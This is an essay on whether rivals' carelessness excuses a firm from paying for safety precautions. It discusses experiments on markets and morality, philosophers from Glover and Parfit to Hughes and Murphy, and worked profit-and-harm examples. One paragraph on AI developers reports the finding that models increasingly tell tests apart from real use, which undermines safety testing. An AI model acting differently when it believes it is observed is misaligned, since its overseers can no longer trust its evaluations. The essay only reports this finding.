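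Fixed prices change the conclusion more seriously. If a regulator sets the price, a supplier can't attract customers by cutting it, so it competes only on care. More competition then reduces care if buyers gain from carelessness and increases it if they value care. Dewatripont and Tirole describe two firms selling at a fixed price, which can be illustrated with invented figures. Two garages each test the exhaust fumes of 50 cars a year and earn 10 per test. Motorists prefer a lenient garage, and each lenient test causes 15 of harm. If both garages are lenient and one turns strict, it loses its 50 customers and 500 of profit, and every car still gets a lenient test. If both are strict and one turns lenient, it takes the other's 50 customers and gains 500, but its 100 lenient tests cause 1,500 of harm. An owner who gives harm to outsiders half the weight of his own profit would therefore be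 strict beside a strict rival and lenient beside a lenient one. When both are lenient, the excuse that "someone else will" may be true only because the other owner reasons in the same way.

Prices also stop being flexible when a firm can't cut them without making a loss. The lone firm, whose safety cost is 12 a unit, is in this position. So is a firm whose safety cost is only 6 if competition has already pushed the price down to 92. Dewatripont and Tirole find that where buyers gain from carelessness, very intense competition drives every supplier towards the standard of the least scrupulous one. A single profit-seeking firm entering a market of charities can be enough to lower all their standards. The irrelevance result therefore offers little reassurance to an unusually careful firm, because it applies to firms that can afford to follow their consciences, and the lone firm complains that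 it can't.

### Evidence on competition and careful conduct

In the best-known experiment on this subject, by Armin Falk and Nora Szech (2013), participants could take 10 euros or save a laboratory mouse that would otherwise be gassed. *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?* (Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir, 2020) reports that 46.0% of those who decided alone took the money. When a seller and a buyer bargained over 20 euros, and a mouse would die if they agreed, 72.2% of sellers were willing to accept 10 or less. In a University of Bonn press release, *Researchers present causal evidence on how markets affect moral values* (2013), Falk pointed to the excuse that "If I don't buy or sell now, someone else will". That excuse can't explain the 72.2%, because nobody else could have made the trade in a market of two, but it may apply in markets with many traders.

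Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir noticed that the lone participants had decided once while the traders had bargained ten times. They repeated the comparison with a different harm, in which the experimenters would not donate 60 Swiss francs for a leprosy patient's surgery if participants took up to 20 francs for themselves. They too found a large gap, with 41.2% of people who decided alone once willing to accept 10 francs or less, compared with 74.5% of those who bargained ten times. But the figure was 41.8% among people who bargained only once and 69.4% among people who decided alone ten times, which does not differ significantly from 74.5%. Repetition accounted for nearly all of the gap. Falk and Szech's method counts a participant's least scrupulous choice, so ten rounds give people ten chances to give in. This may be the more worrying result for a firm that has to renew its safety budget every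 year.

A later experiment by Falk, Szech and Thomas Neuber tests the replacement effect more directly. As Dewatripont and Tirole describe it, some participants decided alone whether to give up 10 euros to save a mouse. Others were in groups of eight, and a mouse could survive only if all eight gave up the money. Participants in the groups were much more likely to keep the money, so people seem to give up less when they expect the harm to happen anyway. Dewatripont and Tirole also cite a 2023 study by Bartling and Özdemir, who found that the replacement excuse has less influence where a strong social norm condemns the act.

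To test the effect of more competition, Bartling and Weber compared their ordinary markets, which had six sellers and five buyers, with markets that had eight sellers and five buyers. Prices fell with eight sellers, but the harmless product's share rose from 44% to 54%, a difference too small to rule out chance. This fits the irrelevance result, since sellers could set their prices freely. However, the extra competition did not bankrupt anyone, because a seller who sold nothing still kept the 100 points that everyone received at the start of each round.

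Evidence from garages looks quite different. In 2013 Victor Bennett, Lamar Pierce, Jason Snyder and Michael Toffel published an analysis of 28 million vehicle emissions tests at more than 11,000 facilities. Garages with more local competitors passed a larger share of the cars they tested, and were more likely to lose a customer whose car they failed. Dewatripont and Tirole's model predicts that competition will do damage in this kind of market, because garages had limited scope to compete on price and most motorists want to pass. The study can't show that every additional pass was dishonest, but unlike any of the laboratory work, it covers real businesses over millions of transactions.

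Dewatripont and Tirole cite research by Richard Arnould, Marianne Bertrand and Kevin Hallock, who found that as competition from for-profit hospitals increased, not-for-profit hospitals tied their managers' pay and dismissals more closely to financial results. This finding concerns managers' incentives and does not show how patients fared.

Unlike these studies, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) involves a race, in which the first to finish takes most of the reward. Its 338 participants played in pairs as companies developing a technology. In each round a player chose safe development, which moved the company forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved it one and a half steps and also paid more immediately. The game lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a one in five chance of being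 the last. The company in front at the end won a prize of 100 units. A winner who had chosen unsafe development could lose everything. The probability of this rose with the share of unsafe rounds, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

The researchers' preregistered hypotheses failed. People facing a maximum risk of 90% were no more careful than those facing 60%, and a separate test of risk appetite did not predict how people played. The researchers then looked for other patterns and found that players tended to choose unsafe development after their opponent had done so. For a player who was level in the race and had just played safe, an unsafe move by the opponent multiplied the odds of an unsafe reply by about 1.8.

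The finding in the paper's title is weaker. Safe players were more likely to switch when they fell behind, but the effect was statistically significant only in the analysis that also accounted for first-round choices, and it did not hold for players whose last move had been unsafe. Fernández Domingos and Han warn that their exploratory results are associations and may not be causal. The game can show how people respond to a rival's risk-taking, but its relevance to a firm that pays to protect others is limited because, as they also acknowledge, unsafe players endangered only themselves.

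Rivalry has evidently not put an end to precautions among AI developers, even though most such efforts remain voluntary. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a government-commissioned review of research, counts twelve companies that published or updated plans in 2025 for managing the risks of more capable models (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026). Several companies released models with extra safeguards that year because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. But a count of published plans does not show what companies spend on safety or what they would spend with fewer rivals. Reliable testing has also become harder, according to the report, because models more often distinguish a test from real use. If so, the same degree of assurance probably costs more than it used to, and a developer that insists on it gives up more to a rival that doesn't.

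### Whether a futile sacrifice is still owed

If the harm will happen anyway, the firm's owners and workers seem to suffer for nothing. In a 1975 paper called "It makes no difference whether or not I do it", the philosopher Jonathan Glover discussed two arguments that people tend to confuse. One of them is that an effect too small to notice doesn't count. To test it, he imagined a hundred armed bandits who come upon a hundred tribesmen, each with a bowl of a hundred beans. If each bandit takes one bowl, each deprives one man of his lunch. If each bandit instead takes a single bean from every bowl, the tribesmen go just as hungry, though no bandit has made a difference that any of them could notice. Glover thought it absurd that the bandits should escape blame by spreading the theft. Small effects count and add up, so a firm can't dismiss the 15 of harm in each unit on the grounds that it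 is only a slight risk to any one person.

But a bandit who stays at home saves a hundred beans only if no other bandit takes his place. Glover gives the example of a scientist who accepts a job developing chemical weapons because somebody else would do the work if he refused. Someone who judges acts only by their results would have to admit that the scientist has a point. At most, they could object that his refusal might encourage others to refuse, or that his successor might not be as good at the job.

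Derek Parfit offered a reply in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). If two people shoot a man at the same moment and either bullet alone would have killed him, neither shot made a difference to whether he died, yet together they killed him. Parfit concluded that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm someone. On this view, a careless firm can't excuse itself by pointing to four others, since the five do the harm together. Parfit explains why the fifth firm shares the blame, but its withdrawal doesn't help outsiders if another firm takes its place.

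Even when a firm's sacrifice doesn't reduce the total harm, it often greatly benefits some of the people at risk. If one pottery stops sending small boys into its stoves and another takes over its orders, as many boys may suffer as before, but they will be different boys. The boys at the first pottery had a claim against their own employer, and he has met it. He could hardly have justified sending them in by saying that a boy in the next town would otherwise have taken their place. A firm therefore still has a duty of justice even if a rival would do the same harm. The Hungarian paprika makers had no right to use lead paint, even if their customers would have bought equally poisonous paprika at the next stall.

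The argument goes the other way for a duty of beneficence, because the reason to help is the good that helping does. If it does none, the reason disappears. Suppose a firm has already made its own product safe and also refuses, at some expense, to supply a dangerous customer, who buys the same goods elsewhere the next day. The refusal has helped nobody, and unless it influences others, the firm may stop refusing without wronging anyone. But rivals seldom replace everything a firm withholds. If they replace 95 units out of 100, withdrawing still prevents the harm that the other 5 would have done. A firm that uses replacement as an excuse should say how much its rivals would really supply, and how soon.

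The hardest cases are those in which the same people are in danger whoever acts. If a careless AI developer could cause a disaster that reached everyone, its withdrawal in favour of an equally careless rival would spare no one. The people at risk could still object to its endangering them, much as Parfit's victim could object to either gunman. But they would gain little if it left, and they would be better off if it stayed when its successor would be more reckless. Suppose the lone firm can't afford the measure that costs 12 but can afford a lesser one that costs 5 and prevents 6 of harm. If it stays, it earns 500 and prevents 600 of harm a year. If it closes and careless rivals take all its customers, it prevents nothing. The outsiders are better off if it stays, although it still causes them 900 a year in harm that it knows how to prevent.

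## Deciding whether rivals' conduct excuses the firm

If outsiders ask the lone firm's managers why they leave that 900 of harm in place, the managers will probably answer that everyone else in the trade does worse, which they could mean as a justification or as an excuse. A justification shows that an act was not wrong, whereas an excuse is a reason not to blame someone for an act that was wrong. Silver and Garofalo, in *Excusing Corporate Wrongdoing and The State of Nature*, give the example of a woman who poisons someone's tea with a spoonful from a bag labelled "sugar". She has done wrong, but because she made a mistake, no one can infer from the act that she wanted to hurt the drinker or didn't care, and blame usually depends on that inference. Managers with a justification may carry on, but those with only an excuse ought to stop.

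People in business often leave it unclear which of the two they are offering. In 2015 Dermot Gleeson, a former chairman of Allied Irish Bank, told an Irish parliamentary inquiry that "no bank could stop a bubble". If his bank had stopped lending, he said, its competitors would have gladly served its customers within a week. This is the replacement effect again, which concerns how much good a refusal would have done. He added that stopping would have damaged the bank, though less than the crash eventually did. That weakens his case, because it means the bank would have been better off refusing. It helps him only if nobody at the bank could have foreseen the crash, which he also claimed.

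### Green's five conditions

Ronald Green, a business ethicist, argues that common practice can sometimes provide a justification. In *When is "Everyone's Doing It" A Moral Justification?* (1991) he proposes five conditions for joining in a widespread but undesirable practice. They are roughly these:

1. Staying out would unavoidably do serious harm to the agent or to people the agent is responsible for.
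2. Joining in would not directly do others as much harm as it avoids.
3. Joining in would not encourage others to behave as badly or worse.
4. Staying out would not discourage others from the practice.
5. Staying out would unavoidably bring serious harm on other people.

Green counts going out of business as unavoidable harm if every way a firm could escape a lesser hardship would put it out of business. To judge whether an act would encourage others, he treats the act as a public rule and considers what would happen if people knew about it, even if they never will. A firm therefore can't meet his conditions by keeping its conduct secret.

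In the five-firm industry, the condition about direct harm is the hardest to meet. If the firm leaves out the measure that costs 6 a unit, it saves at most 600 a year and exposes outsiders to 1,500 in expected harm. At 12 a unit it saves 1,200, still less than the expected harm. Any measure that Hand's formula requires will likewise cost less than the expected harm it prevents. The firm could reply that its closure would cause far greater losses than its accounts show, perhaps because the town has no other employer. Those losses might outweigh the expected harm when the measure costs 12 a unit, but the argument fails at 6 because the firm can pay that and stay open.

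A firm could also argue that if it closed, less careful rivals would take over its customers and do more harm. Green calls this the *Judenrat* condition, after the Jewish councils in German-occupied Europe, whose members often argued that their cooperation prevented something worse. He considers the reasoning valid but observes that the councils' predictions usually proved tragically wrong. A manager who predicts that his rivals would be worse needs good evidence, particularly because the prediction allows him to keep his job.

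Richard De George objected, in *Green and Everybody's Doing It* (1991), that people do not normally accept "everybody's doing it" as a justification for something otherwise immoral. Children try it on their parents without success. When Abraham pleaded for Sodom, he asked God to spare the city if it contained ten just men, and did not argue that anyone was just for doing what everyone else did.

De George is surely right about the bare claim. If a firm had no rivals in its region and could pay for the safety measure without losing sales, it would not matter that firms elsewhere leave it out. But Green's conditions already exclude that firm, because refusing to follow the common practice would not seriously harm it. In his account, common practice matters only because it affects what happens to someone who refuses to join in and what the refusal achieves. One might then ask whether the practice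 itself justifies anything, or whether the justification comes entirely from the ordinary weighing of harms.

Green's reply, *Everyone's Doing It* (1991), draws on Kant's principle that people should act only on rules they could will as universal laws. Green reads this as requiring each agent to think as a lawmaker would. Common practice can then matter, because a lawmaker might permit something in a trade where everybody does it but forbid it where hardly anybody does. However, she would also be making law for the people at risk, who would have little reason to accept a rule that let any firm endanger them once its competitors had begun to.

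### Defence and attack

Gregory Kavka drew a simpler distinction in a 1983 essay, *When two 'wrongs' make a right*. As Silver and Garofalo report, he called a violation of a moral rule defensive if the agent wants to avoid the disadvantage of complying while others do not, and offensive if the agent wants an advantage over people who are complying. He defended only the defensive kind. If the lone firm has been paying 6 a unit while its four rivals pay nothing, and it gives up, its violation is defensive. If all five firms are paying and charging 106, and one drops the measure so that it can charge 105 and win customers, its violation is offensive.

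In *"But everyone else is doing it"* (2018), Heath objects that the distinction depends on what the agent is thinking, which nobody else can see. Suppose all five firms are paying for the safety measure, and one suspects that a second is about to stop. The first firm stops before the second can, and calls this defence. The second sees an unprovoked attack and stops too, which seems to confirm the first firm's suspicion. Soon all five have abandoned the measure, and each believes that it only defended itself. Heath worries that the distinction makes a collective action problem worse because it lets everybody feel entitled to defect.

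Kavka could answer part of this by insisting, as he seems to have done, that others must already be breaking the rule. Outsiders can often check whether a rival has dropped a safety measure, even if they can't tell what its managers intend. But the requirement is hard on a firm that has good evidence that its rivals are about to break the rule and would not survive waiting for them to do it first. Silver and Garofalo think the argument Kavka took from Thomas Hobbes also covers this firm, because the argument depends on what the firm can count on others to do.

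### Hobbes and the firm that fears for its survival

In *Leviathan*, his seventeenth-century defence of strong government, Hobbes described life without it. Two parties are in a state of nature towards each other if neither has authority over the other and no third party has authority over both. Opposing sides in a civil war are in this position, and so are independent nations. Each has to protect itself because nobody makes and enforces rules for both. Hobbes thought moral rules still bind people's consciences in this condition, so people must want to keep the rules and must keep them when it is safe. But someone who kept them while nobody else did would make himself "prey to others", and Hobbes did not think morality could demand this.

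Silver and Garofalo argue from this that an agent is excused for breaking a rule if it has no assurance that others will obey the rules that protect it, and if breaking the rule is necessary to prevent a serious setback to its vital interests. Vital interests include survival and whatever makes a life worth living. Reluctance to be the only honest person is not enough. Someone who breaks a rule in these circumstances may have wished to keep it, so we can't infer that they were indifferent to the victim.

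Silver and Garofalo argue that firms live without a common authority, even though courts enforce their contracts and the police would arrest a competitor who blew up their factory, because the state protects them from crime but not from ruin. It does not prosecute the winner of a price war, and it passes competition laws to keep firms a threat to one another. They compare the market to a fight to the death that a government stages for entertainment. The government may impose rules, such as a ban on forming teams, but these don't make any of the fighters safe.

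The comparison is useful but overstated. The fighters have no choice about taking part, whereas people who found or invest in a firm choose to do so, knowing that firms fail. Losing also kills a fighter, while the owners, managers and workers of a losing firm survive, though usually poorer.

Silver and Garofalo accept that last point and add that a state with courts, police and unemployment benefits secures most people's vital interests even if their employer goes bankrupt. Managers and owners therefore usually can't use the Hobbesian excuse. A manager threatened with dismissal for refusing an order may be able to plead duress, but because of that particular threat, not because of competition in general. Only the firm's survival could be at stake, so the excuse has to be the firm's own.

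This assumes that a firm is an agent with obligations distinct from those of its members, as Peter French maintained, and that its interests matter morally for its own sake. Many philosophers accept the first assumption but reject the second. Rita Manning, Christian List, Philip Pettit and Kendy Hess have denied that firms have rights of the relevant kind, because firms can't feel anything. If they are correct, blaming a firm can't be unfair to it, and its survival doesn't matter in itself when weighed against an injury to a person. However, Thomas Donaldson attributes a few rights to corporations, including a right to exist, and Silver has argued elsewhere that they meet several theories' criteria for moral status.

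Kavka tried to avoid the difficulty by deriving the firm's right to defend itself from the rights of its members. Silver and Garofalo answer that the members' vital interests are not in danger, so the firm cannot derive an excuse from them. That seems correct for a country with a welfare state, but it would be less convincing in the Staffordshire of 1863, where a small master who failed might have faced the workhouse. But the boys who worked in his drying stove had vital interests too. Neither of Silver and Garofalo's conditions requires comparing what the agent stands to lose with what the victims suffer, a comparison Green makes when he weighs direct harm. Without it, the excuse could cover a firm that endangered many lives to stay in business.

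The argument also has an odd result for small businesses. Silver and Garofalo do not count them as agents separate from the people who run them, so they deny them the excuse. They cite an American estimate that half of new businesses close within five years. The firms most likely to close therefore can't use the excuse, while many of those large enough to use it could pay for a safety measure without coming close to closing.

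### What the firm would have to prove

To meet Heath's objection, Silver and Garofalo look at the firm's market position instead of its state of mind. The firm has to show that doing the right thing would leave it at a net competitive disadvantage, after counting its strengths elsewhere. A disadvantage in one line of business is not enough if the firm could absorb it and still be ahead. The disadvantage must also be one that a reasonable management team in the same position would have expected, not one that managers merely imagined. A firm might have an excuse for being the first to adopt a harmful practice, but only if moving first brings a large and lasting lead.

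The harmful conduct must also be necessary. The excuse fails if a reasonable management team could have found a less harmful way to avoid the disadvantage. The firm bears the burden of proof, which is harder to meet in a market with unclear boundaries because the effect of any single decision is harder to show. Certainty isn't required, but the firm must show that it had good reason to expect the harmful conduct to prevent the disadvantage.

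Silver and Garofalo write that a competitive disadvantage threatens a firm's vital interests, but a firm can be at a disadvantage without being in danger. With a safety cost of 6 a unit, the lone firm earns 400 a year if it charges 100 and 560 if it charges 104, while its rivals earn at least 1,000. It could go on like this for decades. The excuse rests on the idea that nobody has to accept ruin, so it should not cover a firm that is only less profitable than its rivals. But if the rivals used their lower costs to bring the price down to 95, the firm would lose 100 a year and could say that its survival was at stake.

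If the measure costs 12 a unit, the firm loses 200 a year from the start. It still has to count its other gains, and those in the earlier example would turn the loss into a profit and leave it with no excuse. Suppose the firm has no such gains but can fit the measure to some units and not others. Each fitted unit costs 12 more and reduces the expected harm to outsiders by 15.

| Units made with the measure | The firm's yearly profit | Harm still done to outsiders |
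|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,500 |
| 66 | 208 | 510 |
| 83 | 4 | 255 |
| 100 | −200 | 0 |

The firm can fit 83 units and stay open, so its survival can excuse it from fitting at most the other 17. If its investors would withdraw their money unless they earned 200 a year, the number it must fit falls to 66. If the measure is all or nothing, the firm can still adopt the cheaper measure, which costs 5 and prevents 6. In each case, being unable to pay for every precaution does not excuse the firm from paying for some. Competition is an even weaker excuse when a duty arises only once. Silver and Garofalo doubt that a single payment or a short period of help, such as making protective equipment during the Covid pandemic, would often put a firm at a competitive disadvantage. A pottery that had to replace its stove once would find it harder to blame competition than one that had to pay more for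 every plate.

The choice between a loose standard and a strict one matters most when all five firms claim the excuse at once. Each can truthfully say that it would lose 200 a year if it alone fitted the measure to every unit. Under the loose standard, all five leave the measure out, outsiders bear 7,500 in harm, and no firm is to blame. If each firm fitted the measure to 83 units, the harm would fall to 1,275. It might fall further, because firms that see their rivals paying for the measure can raise their prices, and would then have no excuse for leaving it off the remaining units.

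Heath describes an industry in which many firms seemed to face ruin. Around 2009 and 2010, loopholes in American regulation rewarded pulp and paper mills for burning more fossil fuel than they needed. Firms did so to avoid bankruptcy, although the environmental damage was obvious. Heath treats such conduct as excused at best, and only if the firm has lobbied for a system that would have prevented it. Someone applying Silver and Garofalo's tests would also ask which mills were really close to bankruptcy and whether each could have survived while burning less.

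### Who is in a position to blame the firm

Even if firms have no excuse, Silver and Garofalo think that the rest of us may be in no position to blame them. People who would do the same under the same pressure are hypocrites if they condemn it. People who helped bring about a wrong, or who profit from it, also lose some of their authority to complain. Voters support competitive markets because they want low prices, and they can foresee that some firms will cut corners to survive. A customer who always buys the cheapest unit arguably has less standing to denounce the firm for leaving out the safety measure.

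This argument doesn't apply to everyone. A neighbour who never bought the product, gains little from its low price and had no say in how the market works is not complicit in the damage to her lungs. The boys in the potteries could not vote, and few of their parents could. A competitor who paid for the safety measure and took the loss is not a hypocrite either, because she has shown what she would do under the same pressure.

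A public that has lost the standing to blame the firm can still ask it to change, regulate it and make it pay for the damage. A thief who tells another thief to stop stealing may be a hypocrite, but he is right that the other should stop.

### Laws that bind a failing firm

Suppose a law does require the measure, and the four rivals ignore it without being caught. In *Breaking the Law Under Competitive Pressure* (2019), Hughes asks whether an honest firm may then break the law too. He imagines widget manufacturers that compete only on price and owe a tax higher than any firm's profit margin. One large producer stops paying the tax and cuts its price. The others can sue, press for better enforcement, appeal to customers or look for savings elsewhere. If none of these works, they must break the law or go out of business. Hughes grants that the honest firms are victims of unfairness, but thinks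 they must often obey the law anyway.

He finds that the usual theories of why people should obey the law don't settle the matter. According to fair-play theories, someone who breaks the law takes a free ride on those who keep it, like a passenger who jumps the turnstile on the underground. That explains why a firm should pay its taxes when almost everyone else does. But in the philosopher George Klosko's version, the duty holds only if the benefits and burdens of cooperation are fairly distributed, and here they are not. The honest firm must either treat those who obey unfairly or be treated unfairly by those who don't. Fair play gives it no clear reason to choose the second, particularly if obeying would put it out of business.

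Theories that make obedience one duty among several also show only that the firm has some reason to obey, not that this reason outweighs its complaint about its rivals. Christopher Wellman, for example, bases the duty to obey on a duty to rescue people from the dangers of lawlessness when doing so is not unreasonably burdensome. A firm facing bankruptcy can argue that the burden is unreasonable.

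Hughes begins his own argument by noting that every business needs premises, equipment and money, and claims a right to have other people leave them alone. That right depends largely on law, since no natural right determines who owns a share certificate or a bank balance, and many parcels of land have at some time changed hands by force or fraud. He adds a limited form of Kant's universal law, that people should not act on reasoning if their own purposes would prevent them from accepting it in others.

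Suppose a firm evades tax because its competitors do, on the principle that one may break laws about property to avoid being treated unfairly. Tax evasion is unfair to the public, so by the same principle the public could shoplift from the firm, and the firm would have no standing to complain. It can't accept that, because it could not trade if others respected its property only when they felt fairly treated. So it must obey laws that allocate resources, even if it fails as a result. Hughes includes laws on tax, overtime pay and air pollution, counting pollution laws because they entitle the public to clean air. He exempts only transparently unjust laws, and a law does not become unjust because the state can't enforce it fully. He blames the honest firm's position entirely on the rivals who cheat.

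His exceptions are narrow. Nobody has to obey such a law if they or their children would die as a result, unless some natural moral duty requires it. He gives the example of domestic workers who have no other income and would starve if they paid tax on their wages. This exception covers people's lives but not the survival of companies, which agrees with Silver and Garofalo's conclusion about owners and managers. A law also stops binding people when a custom has replaced it. In Shasta County, California, ranchers settled who should pay for fences by local norms that differed from the legal rules. In Italy in the 1970s, tax officials expected firms to understate their profits, answered each return with a bill for several times the amount it showed, and then negotiated. But a custom exists only if the community at large accepts it. Cheating by many firms in a trade is only a bad habit if the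 public expects them to pay.

The remaining exception covers useful laws that no business strictly depends on. Hughes describes a removal company that ignores one-hour parking limits so that its lorries can deliver faster. Its competitors would lose business if they obeyed the limits. They need somewhere to park but not the most efficient possible allocation of kerb space, so they can consistently give up that benefit and break the limits too. Safety rules do not belong in this group, because everybody needs to know what precautions to expect from others. Hughes says that firms must respect tort law and safety regulations even under competitive pressure.

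If a law required the measure, Hughes's view would therefore be that the firm must comply whether the measure cost 6 or 12 a unit. The firm would earn less at 6, and at 12 it would eventually have to close if it found no other way to cover the loss. This is compatible with Silver and Garofalo's excuse, because Hughes is asking what the firm ought to do and they are asking whether to blame it for not doing it. Their excuse does not give a manager permission to break the law.

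### When no law requires the measure

Hughes's main argument doesn't transfer directly to an unregulated risk. It depends on laws that fix who is entitled to what, and a firm that omits a precaution no law mentions has not taken anything the law assigned to somebody else. But some law usually applies even where there is no specific rule. Negligence law may already require the precaution, as it did for the tug owners in The T.J. Hooper, and negligence is part of the tort law that Hughes thinks a firm must respect whatever its competitors do.

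Hughes also notes that some laws only restate or help to enforce a moral duty that exists without them. Whether one may ever break such a law depends on the weight of that duty. The duty not to injure people is of this kind, so it binds a firm even before Parliament acts. A consistency argument like his also applies here. The firm relies on its suppliers not to sell it boilers that explode, and it would not accept a boilermaker's excuse that other boilermakers are equally careless. It can't then tell its neighbours that competition excuses it from taking care not to injure them.

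This reasoning is strongest where the danger is clear, as with a measure that costs 6 or 12 and prevents 15. It is weaker where informed people disagree about how large the risk is and what precaution it calls for. Hughes thinks one purpose of law is to settle such disagreements, and until it does, outsiders have no definite standard to hold the firm to. Rivals' conduct may matter more in these cases. Suppose the five firms agree to hold back every new product for three months so that outsiders can test it, although each firm's own careful tests have found nothing wrong. One firm then breaks the agreement and starts taking the others' customers. If the delay was an extra safeguard that the firms owed to no one in particular, the others may be justified in abandoning it, much as the removal companies may ignore the parking limits. They would not be justified if the tests had found a serious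 fault.

So the firm needs to know what it owes before it can tell whether its rivals' conduct releases it. If the precaution is a duty of justice, competition hardly ever makes it right to omit the precaution, though severe pressure may reduce the blame. If it is a duty to help others at moderate cost, competition can push the cost above that level, and the firm then needs no excuse for stopping.

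### What the injured are still owed

An excuse affects whether a firm is to blame, but the people it injured usually need something else, such as compensation. The woman who mistook poison for sugar may be excused, but she should at least call an ambulance. Similarly, Silver and Garofalo say that an excused firm would still have to compensate its victims under civil law and might still face criminal punishment. They add that the individuals who carried out the firm's policy could not use its excuse, which belongs only to the firm.

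If an excused firm still had to compensate the people it harmed, the excuse would often not keep it in business. At a safety cost of 12 a unit, the firm earns 1,000 a year if it leaves the measure out, but would lose 500 if it paid outsiders for the 1,500 in expected harm. It would lose 251 if it fitted 83 units and paid for the harm from the rest, and 200 if it fitted all 100, the smallest loss of the three. Leaving out the measure keeps the firm open only because outsiders bear a cost that it should have paid. The firm may be excused for not having found a better way, but this doesn't entitle it to keep the money. If it can't pay the outsiders in full, it still owes them the rest.

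The outsiders may also have a claim against the society that arranged the competition. Silver and Garofalo suggest that if a competitive market is too valuable to give up, and its firms have an excuse for the harm they do, society may have to reduce or repair the damage. That obligation would add to the firm's own without replacing it.

The excuse also lasts only as long as the necessity. If the cost of the measure fell from 12 a unit to 9, the firm could fit every unit, charge 100 and earn 100 a year. It could then no longer say that it had to choose between its neighbours' safety and its own survival, even if its rivals had changed nothing.

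## Deciding how much of the loss the firm must absorb

A firm with no excuse for leaving out the safety measure must adopt it, but its managers may still object to paying more because their rivals pay nothing. Moral philosophers discuss a similar complaint from people who give to famine relief or rescue drowning strangers, and who have more to do because others do less. The managers could borrow these people's arguments, but those arguments concern duties to help, and the firm itself creates the danger.

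### Helping while others stand by

In 1972 Peter Singer argued that anyone who can save a drowning child by getting muddy ought to do it, and that the same reasoning applies to giving to famine relief. His argument seems to require well-off people to keep giving until another gift would hurt them as much as it helped the recipients. They have to give so much only because so few others give. Murphy (2000), in *Moral Demands in Nonideal Theory*, concludes that such a principle is unfair to the people who follow it. He treats beneficence as a joint undertaking, in which each person owes a fair share of what everybody together should do. No one has to take on the work that others leave undone, known as the slack. Noggle (2009), in *Give Till It Hurts?*, quotes the resulting limit, which is that a person's duty of beneficence should not be more demanding when others fail to comply than it would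 be if they all did.

A problem arises when taking up the slack would be easy and leaving it would be terrible. *Fairness and Fair Shares* (Horton, 2011) describes two passers-by, Jane and John, who find two children drowning. Each could easily save one, but John refuses. Murphy accepts that, on his view, Jane may stop after saving one child. Richard Arneson gives a more extreme example, in which a hundred people are drowning near a hundred bystanders who have a hundred life-preservers between them. Mel throws one and nobody else does anything. By Murphy's standard, she has done her duty.

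Horton tries to keep what is right in Murphy's complaint while avoiding this result. Murphy himself hesitated to call the extra demand unfair in the ordinary sense, because the principle applies equally to everyone. Horton replies with the story of a prisoner, Jake, who does a month's extra work in return for extra rations. The warden then insists on a second month, and says in his defence that he treats every prisoner the same way, but he is treating them all unfairly. So it may well be unfair to expect Jane to save both children, but unfairness comes in degrees and other considerations can outweigh it. The unfairness of having to make a second short swim is small compared with the importance of a child's life. Horton thinks the objection gets stronger as the extra burden grows, and may prevail when the burden is heavy even if the benefit is great.

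Miller (2013), in *Taking up the slack?*, asks what justice requires when several agents could avert a harm together and each knows her fair part. His cases include rescues, fishing quotas and targets for cutting greenhouse gas emissions. He largely sides with Murphy, but for a different reason. He thinks that when somebody shirks, the responsibility stays with the shirker and does not pass to those who have done their part. They may have a humanitarian reason to do more, but justice does not require it and nobody may force them.

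Anja Karnein grants that the responsibility stays where it was and that doing more is unfair on the rescuer, but she denies that this settles the matter. She separates what Jane owes the second child from how Jane stands towards John. *Slack Taking and Burden Dumping* (Finley, 2023) similarly argues that a shirker wrongs both the person he fails to save and the rescuer on whom he dumps his burden. After a boat carrying about five hundred migrants sank off Lampedusa in 2013, the Italian navy ran a rescue programme for a year, and Italy asked the rest of the European Union to share the cost. Its complaint was against the other governments, and would have made little sense against the people in the boats. The blog post *fair shares and others responsibilities* (2008) observes that people in need should not have to suffer for other people's failings.

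Zofia Stemplowska, who has applied the question to countries that refuse refugees, argues against the idea of a fixed share. Hardly anyone doubts that strangers can have a duty to help children orphaned by murder, so other people's wrongdoing can add to what we owe. She also gives an example she credits to Victor Tadros. Ten adults stand by a lake where ten children are drowning, and one adult, a strong swimmer, easily saves all the children. If a person's duty didn't depend on what others do, the other nine adults would each still have to save a child. Murphy could answer that their duty lapses because nobody is left to save, but then the duty depends on what remains to be done, and more remains when others do nothing.

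Stemplowska confines her argument to people in dire need and to burdens that a helper can reasonably bear. She doubts that parents must take up the slack when others leave a school event without tidying up. Even so, *The limits of nonideal duties (2024)*, a partial defence of Murphy, objects that people who favour taking up the slack tend not to explain where the duty ends. L. Jonathan Cohen worried instead that shirkers will shirk more readily if they know that "those with tenderer consciences" will make good the deficiency. Finley answers that the shirkers remain in the wrong, but he admits that he has no reply if the worry is only about how people behave. That worry is reasonable for firms, which study their competitors closely. Still, where lives are at stake and the burden is moderate, Karnein and Stemplowska seem to have the stronger argument, because Jane can't justify leaving the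 second child by saying that John ought to have come.

### Splitting the firm's loss

The lone firm differs from Jane because nobody expects it to take up the slack. In its industry, the slack is the 400 units that its four rivals make without the safety measure, which cause 6,000 in expected harm a year and would cost 2,400 to make safe. Outsiders want the lone firm to make only its own 100 units safe, as it would have to if every firm complied. If they all did, it would lose nothing, as long as customers accepted the higher price. Acting alone at a price of 100, it loses 600. Its task is the same but more expensive, much as Jane's task of reaching one child would be harder if John had taken the only boat and she had to swim.

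The firm could still avoid part of the 600 loss without making its own units less safe. At a price of 104 it would lose only 440. It gives up the other 160 to keep customers from going to careless rivals. The firm has a duty to make its own units safe for the people they would endanger, but the 160 goes toward protecting people from harm that other firms would do.

| Part of the loss | Yearly cost to the firm | Expected harm prevented | Who would otherwise do the harm |
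|---|---|---|---|
| Making its own units safe and charging 104 | 440 | 1,050 | The firm |
| Holding the price at 100 | 160 | 450 | Its rivals |

Murphy would not require the firm to absorb the loss of 160, because it would lose nothing if every firm complied. Stemplowska and Karnein would instead consider the people in danger. If the 450 in harm represents deaths and crippling injuries, and the firm can survive on the 400 it has left, it probably ought to hold its price. The firm is justified in charging 104 if the harm is dirty washing.

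If Murphy's limit also covered the 440, the firm would not have to make even one unit safe, because Noggle reads the limit as one on sacrifice and the firm sacrifices nothing under full compliance. Suppose instead that full compliance would cost each firm 100 in lost sales. The lone firm could then make 16 units safe for 96 and leave the other 84 as they were. It is hard to believe that a duty not to injure people would allow either result. By the same reasoning, a Hungarian paprika maker could have gone back to lead paint as soon as his competitors' use of it made clean paprika unprofitable.

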